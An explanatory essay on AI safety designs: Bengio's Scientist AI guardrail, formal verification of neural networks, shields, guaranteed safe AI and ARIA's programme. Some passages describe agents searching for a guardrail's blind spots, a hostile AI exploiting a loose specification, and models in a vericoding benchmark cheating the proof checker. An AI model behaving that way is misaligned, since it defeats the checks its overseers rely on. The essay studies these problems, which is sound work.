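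One of Bengio's replies, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, was that the system could estimate how far to trust each of its answers. For example, it might estimate the risk of an action at 0.5%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 8%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would then refuse the action. This should stop many attacks, though an agent could still look for actions where the system is confident but wrong. Bengio said he had a recipe for training these confidence estimates, but the theory paper that followed in July lists an explicit estimator of the guardrail's error as future work.

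He also argued that an honest system would hedge when it was unsure what a safety rule meant, which would usually lead the guardrail to refuse. The 2024 paper had already included a mathematical version of this kind of caution and tested it in the bandit game. This reply therefore has the most support of those he gave, but this kind of caution has not been tested against an agent trying to get around it.

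His most ambitious reply is to derive the policy, the part that chooses actions, from the same neural network as the guardrail. The policy would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the goal, and the guardrail how likely it is to cause harm. A separately trained agent might have learned something about a dangerous action that its guardrail hasn't. A shared network would largely remove that advantage, and developers could avoid optimising the policy heavily where the guardrail is uncertain.

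However, sharing a network doesn't remove the effect of searching. A program that compares 10,000 actions can still choose one whose danger the network has underestimated, because that action looks both effective and safe. Bengio said that the mathematics behind the Predictor could give such an agent similar guarantees. The July paper does not include that proof and leaves safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work. In the interview, he described planned experiments that would test models' honesty and ability, but not this defence.

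### Does an agentic Scientist AI abandon the original idea?

Bengio described the guardrail as an early step and an agentic Scientist AI as the next one. He admitted that his earlier presentations had focused on non-agentic predictors and could have explained the plan better. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, he still presented the proposal as "non-agentic but fully trustworthy AIs" that could monitor untrusted agents.

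On one reading, LawZero has given up its central idea. It originally proposed to make AI safe by restricting the AI's goals and means of acting, both of which an agent needs. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wanted to use the non-agentic system to help find out whether safe superintelligent agents were possible. A year later, Bengio was working on a design for such an agent. Wiblin recalled that people had once criticised the Scientist AI for being too easy to convert into an agent, a conversion that is now part of the plan.

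The other reading is that LawZero always objected mainly to hidden goals and is now completing the design. The 2025 paper had already suggested that "a Scientist AI turned into an agent" might be a good starting point for guarding powerful agents more reliably. An agent could also make up for the Predictor's inability to run experiments. In the earlier example, two equally likely theories give a drug an 80% and a 20% chance of working, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which theory is right. Trying the drug on one patient would remove about 0.28 bits of that on average, while a test whose result both theories predict equally would remove none. A program could use the Predictor to calculate this for each possible experiment, then run the most informative one that stays within a harm limit. Companies also want to buy agents, so a safe one might get used.

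The second reading fits the published plans better, but whether it holds depends on how LawZero builds the agent. If ordinary code queries the Predictor about each action, people can still inspect the goal. Bengio also spoke of training the policy, which could move some of the agency into the network's weights, where it is hard to read.

The original case against agents still applies to an agentic Scientist AI, even if everyone can read its goal. Its safety would depend heavily on whether the guardrail can withstand a capable search for its mistakes, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

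## What can be proved about a bounded system?

If a guardrail makes no mistakes, an agent searching for them will find none. *Formal verification* can rule out mistakes of a given kind in some systems by proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot rule them out because it covers only a sample of the inputs.

To verify a neural network, engineers need the network, a set of inputs and a *specification*, a precise statement of what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier then searches the set for an input whose output violates the specification. It either finds one, called a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

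### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. Its output is

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂).

Each half of this formula is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the specification requires *y* to be at most 3.

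The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit gives something between 0 and 2, and the output is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, because the method doesn't account for the fact that raising *x*₂ increases one sum while lowering the other.

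Splitting the problem in two recovers some of this information. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, the first unit can still reach 2, but *x*₁ − *x*₂ is now at most 1, so the output is at most 3. If *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, the second unit can reach 2 and the first can reach only 1, so the limit is again 3. Every possible input falls in one of these halves, so the proof is complete.

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever *x*₁ is 1. Thinner slices bring the calculated limit closer to it. With slices of width *w*, interval arithmetic gives a limit of 2 + *w*, so proving "at most 2.1" takes 20 slices. The network does not meet a requirement of "at most 1.5", and the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 is a counterexample.

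Modern verifiers can often avoid splitting by keeping track of formulas instead of just two numbers. If *z* is between −2 and 2, then max(0, *z*) is never more than *z*/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2.

The *x*₂ terms cancel, and *x*₁ is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. Carrying limits like these through a network layer by layer is called *bound propagation*.

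### Why the number of cases grows so fast

When the limit isn't tight enough, verifiers use *branch-and-bound*. They split the problem, calculate a limit for each part, and keep splitting the parts that remain unproved. Along the way, many also test inputs that look likely to be counterexamples.

A verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or it can split on a unit, considering separately the case where the unit passes on its input and the case where it outputs zero. The small network has two units, so there are four cases, in which the output is 2*x*₁, *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ or 0. None of these can exceed 2, so four cases are enough to prove the exact maximum.

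Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges has the same problem. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts.

A verifier can skip most of these cases. If *x*₁ is at least 0.5 and *x*₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can be negative, so both units pass on their inputs and the verifier has nothing to split. But nobody knows how to make this work for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any puzzle of a standard logical type into a question about a network. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all of those puzzles quickly, which no known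 method can do.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

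Engineers had previously checked such systems with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Reluplex could rule it out for a precisely defined situation. One specification covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both travelling at more than 950 feet per second. It requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score.

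The researchers checked ten requirements, including these:

| Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
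| Intruder ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Always "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

They proved the other four. The counterexample in the last row was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

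Reluplex managed this by delaying its splits. It adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input during the search. It splits on a unit only after repairing the same mismatch five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simpler test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three.

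Proof time depended heavily on the size of the input range. For one test point, proving that the advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01, but about four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and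 1,182 counterexamples.

The aircraft networks have become an easy benchmark. Three tools answered all 186 questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, whereas the questions originally took from seconds to days. Splitting is still essential. A deliberately simple entrant that used bound propagation without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 requirements that were true.

The table gives the best result in 2026 on several benchmarks:

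| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Typical requirement | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | No wrong advisory in a given situation | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same label for rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generator with a distance checker | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The car in the picture is at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
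| Classifier of indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Photo classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest image generator has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an aircraft network, but it also has only five inputs, which the verification questions restrict to small ranges. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the 18 questions about it range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. The transformers, which use the same basic architecture as large language models, were much smaller, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They labelled only about 60% of ordinary test photos correctly.

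Other benchmarks cover different kinds of requirements, such as that a larger input always produces a larger output, that a network's plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's physical limits, or that a drone's controller is stable. A new specification format can also express requirements that involve several networks at once.

The 94% figure needs some caution. The sentence classifier accounts for almost a third of the questions, and without it the winner's share falls to 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also choose their difficulty. On one designed to be hard, the winner settled only 38 of 60 questions, even though the developers had trained the networks specifically to make proofs possible. One of these networks labels 57% of test photos correctly, but a verifier can guarantee the right label for only 35% when every colour value can change by up to 8 levels out of 255.

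### Overriding a controller that nobody can verify

Engineers can sometimes get a guarantee without verifying the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield*, a small component between a learned controller and the world that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. In another version, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from.

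One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller learns by trial and error when to open the inlet valve so that heating uses as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while users draw off 0 to 1 litres per second.

If the controller opened the valve at 94 litres while nobody was using water, three seconds at 2 litres per second would fill the tank to 100, and the controller could not close the valve in time. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed whenever the level is above 93 litres. It also prevents the controller from closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before it could open again.

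Engineers calculate these rules in advance by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses any flow of water that the model allows, and the controller chooses a valve position. A program works out the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking the rules, and the shield blocks any action that might lead outside those states. The game for the water tank has only 602 states. The amount of calculation depends on the size of this model, not that of the learned controller, which could be a network far too large to verify.

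The Scientist AI's guardrail estimates the risk of each action as it comes up, but a shield doesn't. If the model of the tank is right, no sequence of actions the controller finds can make the tank overflow. But the shield has to stay in place after training, because the controller may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces. The controller is also still an agent that pursues its reward, though it has fewer ways to affect the world.

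Writing the model is the difficult part. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it automatically for small grid worlds, because a grid world is a program with known rules. In one of them, an agent has to cross slippery ground without falling into lava. But to model a real water tank, someone has to find out how fast the water can flow.

### What a proof leaves out

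If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank would need to hold 102 litres. The proof would remain valid, but only for a tank with the inflow it assumed. The competition's drone benchmark has the same limitation. Two tools settled all 80 of its questions, but the benchmark models the drone's motion with a small neural network that only approximates the physics. Sensors can also fail. If an aircraft's radar reports an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is actually at 1,600, a proof about intruders at 1,600 feet doesn't help.

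The specification may also be wrong. In 2017, 35 of the aircraft networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is slow and far away. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory. A harmless violation like this wastes some time, but a missing requirement is more dangerous, because a network could satisfy all ten requirements and still let two aircraft collide. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

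A proof is also limited to inputs within its range. The one about intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Verifiers settled 99 of the 100 questions about indoor objects partly because the camera movements were very small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot that bumps into a table will move its camera much further.

Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but real hardware rounds numbers, so a proof that an output never exceeds 5 may not rule out 5.0000005. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that reduced the errors but could not guarantee a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a requirement only if a small tolerance was allowed. In principle, one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.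 The 2026 rules reduced this problem but did not remove it. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the stated range, but its output may still fall just short of breaking the requirement. Such a counterexample earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claims a proof, so both tools can still score.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools that took part in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, got full marks on a 60-question benchmark even though it only samples inputs and its developer describes its positive verdicts as unsound.

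The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It had no recorded errors, but a checkable proof would be a much better reason to trust it.

### Why "does not deceive" is harder to specify than "does not turn left here"

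Engineers can fully specify the property "does not turn left here" for a neural network that gives turn advisories to aircraft. "Here" is a range for each of the network's five inputs, and "does not turn left" means that neither left-turn advisory gets the lowest score. A verifier needs only the network to check this property.

Proving that a system does not deceive requires much more than checking its output. Suppose a chatbot tells a depositor that a bank is safe. To decide whether this is deceptive, a verifier would need to know whether the bank is safe, what the chatbot had learned about it, and what the depositor will conclude. Nobody has a formula for any of these, and even the Scientist AI's designers have only a partial way to find out what a network has learned. Requiring every sentence to be true would not be enough, because a literature review can mislead people by accurately summarizing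 one-sided studies.

The set of inputs is also hard to define. An engineer can specify every distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet by giving the two endpoints, but all the ways of asking whether a bank is safe can't be specified like that.

The competition's sentence classifier comes closest to a proof about honesty. Its designers cite European rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so part of the benchmark concerns recognising questions such as "are you a robot?". They generated rewordings of such sentences, used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the correct label. The rest of the benchmark applies the same method to medical questions.

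The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence. A real rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Another language model, Vicuna, produced some of the rewordings, so the proof relies on unverified networks to define what counts as the same question.

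Even a perfect proof would show only that the classifier recognises the question. The chatbot could still lie in its answer. An engineer could add ordinary code that gives a fixed, truthful reply whenever the classifier recognises the question. This would rule out one lie for the wordings the proof covers, but the chatbot could still mislead the depositor about the bank.

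## Could such proofs cover a general-purpose AI?

Verifiers struggle with networks far smaller than the ones behind chatbots, and nobody can write a formula for "does not deceive". Some researchers still hope for mathematical guarantees for very capable AI, mostly by checking what it proposes to do instead of analysing the network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex, and Yoshua Bengio.

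*Guaranteed safe AI* has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The aircraft proofs in the previous section had no world model, while the water tank's shield relied on one.

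### An hour on a small power grid

Suppose an AI manages the electricity supply on an island that has wind turbines, a gas plant and a battery. Before each hour, it decides how much of the battery's charge to sell to a neighbouring island and how much to keep. All the figures in this example are invented.

In the world model, demand stays between 90 and 110 megawatts, and the wind supplies between 20 and 35. The gas plant can produce between 40 and 80 megawatts, and the battery can deliver up to 15. The model sets limits on demand and wind rather than predicting them, and the proof has to hold for everything within those limits. The specification requires supply to match demand throughout the hour.

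The AI proposes to keep 12 megawatt-hours in the battery. In the worst case, demand is 110 megawatts and the wind supplies 20, so the gas plant and the battery must supply the other 90. The gas plant can provide 80, which leaves 10 for the battery. Over an hour, that uses 10 of its 12 megawatt-hours. At the other extreme, demand is 90 and the wind supplies 35, which leaves 55 megawatts for the gas plant, within its range. Every other combination falls between these two, so the verifier accepts the plan. It would have rejected a plan to keep only 8 megawatt-hours.

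This proves that the island won't run short if the model is right. Engineers have to use measurements to support the model's assumptions that demand will stay below 110 megawatts, that the battery's gauge is accurate and that the gas plant will respond in time. The specification also leaves out cables, so a plan could pass and still overload one.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in any one hour, a plan that is proved safe for *n* hours will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

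(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.001, this gives 97.6% for a day and 84.5% for a week, but only about 0.02% for a year. These are minimums, so the real figures may be much higher, but ε is itself an unproven estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a system for short periods, watching for observations that contradict the model, and having a trustworthy backup controller take over if any appear.

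The island's model is simple enough to write by hand. In more complicated settings, developers might have to use a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such simulators near the bottom of their scale of world models. A learned set of causal theories, like the one LawZero wants, ranks higher, and higher still if human experts have audited it. Specifications range from a sentence that another AI interprets to a complete formal account of everything people want.

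### Checking the answer instead of the AI

The verifier on the island checked the AI's plan, not the AI itself. A proof about the AI would have to show that its network never proposes a bad plan, which would mean covering the enormous number of cases described in the previous section. Checking one plan took a few sums, which would be the same whether the plan came from a network with a trillion parameters or from a human engineer.

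Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases its whole approach on the difference between finding a proof, which can be extremely hard, and checking one, which is easy. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. No AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement. If the checker works, people can therefore accept an AI's proofs without trusting its motives. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be only a few hundred lines of code.

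A program that comes with a proof of its own compliance is called *proof-carrying code*, an idea the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful algorithms and write them as proof-carrying code, for hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. They expect the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify easily.

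This would solve the problem of network size wherever ordinary code can do the job, as it can for a power schedule. It is much less clear whether it would work for tasks such as translation or conversation, where neural networks do things that nobody knows how to program by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that researchers will learn to extract the algorithms from networks and rewrite them as verifiable code. Otherwise, the most general abilities of a general-purpose AI would remain in its unverified part.

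A proof also restricts the AI only as far as the specification does. The island's verifier accepts any charge of 10 megawatt-hours or more. A hostile AI could always keep the charge at exactly 10, so the island would run short of power if demand stayed at 111 megawatts for an hour while the wind was weak.

Some systems, such as a controller that corrects the grid's frequency many times a second, act too often for anyone to check each action in advance. For these, engineers can use a *certificate*, a mathematical object that shows the system will stay within safe limits. Suppose each correction leaves at most 80% of the previous deviation from 50 hertz, and new disturbances add at most 0.03 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.15 hertz now, it will be at most 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.15 hertz after the next correction, and after every later one. The certificate is the range of deviations from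 −0.15 to 0.15 hertz.

Real grids need far more complicated certificates. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann suggests training neural networks to find them, including for grids that a neural network controls. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding it. But someone still has to show that the controller leaves at most 80% of the deviation in every situation, and if the controller is a neural network, the difficulty of showing this again depends on the network's size.

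### How much verified code can AI write?

Software is a good place to test this approach because many programs need little or no world model. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models could write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They call this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", where AI writes a program from an informal description without a proof.

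One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the output to be another such list, whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. The model writes the program and the proof, and a verifier checks them. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks.

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus, which verifies programs in the language Rust, leave much of the proof to automatic solvers. In Lean, the model has to build more of the proof itself. These are the main results for nine models:

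| Language | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column is a fair measure of what the nine models can do together, because the user can keep any program that passes. With ordinary code, the user would have to work out which of the nine programs was right. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs must handle details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the space set aside for them. They attribute the low score in Lean mostly to training that focused on mathematics instead of software.

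Models do better when someone has already written the program and they only have to help the verifier prove it correct. On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. All the models together reached 96%.

The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that nearly a quarter had valid proofs of something other than the intended requirement. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated ones. The researchers also had to block attempts to cheat, such as inserting a command that tells the checker to accept a claim without proof.

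Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and models failed more often as their solutions got longer. By comparison, Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, but without a proof. Newer benchmarks are moving towards realistic projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, uses *Dalek Bench*, in which models have to complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase.

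AI has advanced faster in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on MiniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025. Seed-Prover, the system that scored 99.6%, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a geometry program. Genewein and colleagues list many Lean manuscripts, which suggests that this progress continued in 2026.

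Mathematics is the easiest case for guaranteed safe AI, because a theorem is its own specification and there is no outside world to model. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that it will be able to find the proofs, but hardly any evidence that anyone will be able to write good world models.

### What ARIA is building

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on all three parts since 2024, in a programme that David Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials. ARIA planned to fund tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning research to build AI that could use those tools, and trials in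 real industries.

The programme has changed a great deal since then. Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work to the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of trials in physical industries and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

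The work on tools now has four parts. Theorists are developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Engineers are designing a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof, so that many AI agents can build on one another's results without having to trust one another. Another group is working on ways to help people write and check specifications, such as showing them edge cases and counterexamples. The fourth part covers social questions, such as who decides which risks are acceptable.

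The demonstrations are at an earlier stage. For SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising applications, which they are now building and testing with companies. A power grid project at Oxford is closer to the island example. The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that learning agents could coordinate many small devices on the grid, but that operators haven't adopted them because the agents lack safety guarantees. One of the project's first aims is to develop test problems.

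For cybersecurity, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. There is a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

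ARIA changed course because of timing and politics, so its decision doesn't show that gatekeepers are impossible. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and it now aims mainly to verify what AI produces for particular systems. Whether a gatekeeper could make a general-purpose AI safe may remain untested.

### Proofs about bodies and minds

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that proofs are useful for software but doubts that they can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software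 would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

Dickson also says that supporters mostly expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't depend on this, and that a specification can limit the probability of harm. That is a fair correction for Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro made stronger claims, including that people who want to be sure an AI never lies or invents biological weapons should run only versions that provably never do either.

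The biology debate is mainly about machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies whether a DNA sequence's risk of harm is below a cautious limit. Dickson answers that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that this kind of proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

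A commenter under Dickson's essay objected that the proposals also include a much narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating a body. The machine could, for example, refuse any order containing a 50-letter stretch of a listed virus, even with up to two letters changed. Each stretch has 11,176 such variants, and a proof could show that the program catches all of them. The machine would still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Dickson is right about new pathogens, but he underestimates how useful the narrower proof could be.

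A perfect model would also need accurate starting data. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise in a footnote that physics alone cannot reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the details of human cells. They suggest inferring these details from observations and treating the remaining uncertainty cautiously. Dickson points out that Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping the whole brain at the same level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

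Caution can make up for missing data only when the range of possibilities is fairly narrow. The island's operators don't need to know who will switch on a kettle, because 110 megawatts is a plausible upper limit on demand. But if scientists know very little about how a new molecule affects the body, a cautious verifier has to allow for so many harmful effects that it rejects nearly everything.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human behaviour in the same way, by listing every way people might behave and requiring the system to be safe in each case. This works for electricity demand, but a person might do something terrible after reading almost any message, so a chatbot that had to be safe for every possible reader could say almost nothing. Narrowing the list would require a reliable theory of how people respond to persuasion. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed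 Safe AI* asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. The essay presents the approach as suited to AI that might be unsafe to talk to directly. Keeping such an AI away from people and releasing only checked results is a sensible precaution, but it means giving up the general-purpose assistant.

Harm is hard to specify even with a good model. Dickson mentions genuine photographs that mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is vague, and warn that an easier-to-measure substitute may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what people want, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. The first reply is true but doesn't make the specification easier to write. The help from AI seems more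 promising, because people can judge a surprising example without being able to write the rule it breaks.

Dalrymple and colleagues give another answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to harm humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI that plans to poison people needs to know about only one poison, while a verifier has to recognise all of them.

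Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and data, where he thought major help would come only from superhuman AI, and too late. Results since then fit his prediction about proofs well. It is still unclear whether he was right about models and data, which matters more for whether guaranteed safe AI can ever cover general-purpose systems.

### Tasks within reach

The approach is most credible now for mathematics and for small pieces of software with clear requirements, such as cryptographic code, parts of an operating system or a firewall. A mistake in these can have serious consequences, which justifies the work of writing a careful specification.

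Translating old programs into safer languages is another promising use. The specification can require the new program to behave like the old one, so nobody has to write down everything the program should do. But an exact translation will also reproduce the old program's mistakes, so engineers need extra requirements to remove security holes. Proving that the two versions match is also harder when their structures differ greatly.

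Plans for power grids, warehouses and similar operations are plausible next candidates for such proofs, because operators already measure the important quantities and know roughly how much they can vary. A proof would guarantee something only about the operators' model, so they would still need monitoring and backup systems. For open-ended advice, persuasion or the design of new organisms, nobody has a world model or a specification good enough to make a proof very useful.

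In the credible cases, a general-purpose AI can still write the program, find the proof and suggest improvements to the specification, while a small checker accepts or rejects the result. The guarantee then covers that result but nothing else the AI might do.

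## Which risks fall without agency, and which remain?

Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody can write a specification for most of the harms people fear from AI. Researchers comparing agents with non-agents therefore have to study what existing systems have done and rely on argument for the rest. In this table, an agent is a system that developers trained to get results and that can act on computers by itself. A non-agent only returns answers, and nobody has trained it on the effects of those answers.

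| Risk | Agent | Non-agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | Training for results can reinforce goals nobody wanted | Probably much lower | Partly observed for agents, argued for non-agents |
| Unauthorised action | Can break into real systems unasked | Very low while people decide what to run | Observed for agents, follows from the design for non-agents |
| Misuse | Can carry out a criminal's plan | Can explain a plan, but someone has to carry it out | Trials of chatbots, argued for the difference |
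| Honest error | May act on a mistake before anyone notices | Also makes mistakes, but a person can check first | Observed for agents and chatbots |
| Manipulation of users | Can persuade people and choose whom to contact | Less reason to manipulate, but long answers can still persuade | Observed for chatbots told to persuade |
| Over-reliance | People stop supervising | People stop checking | Mostly argued |
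| Concentration of power | Can replace staff whom a powerful owner would need | Still gives its owner better advice | Argued |

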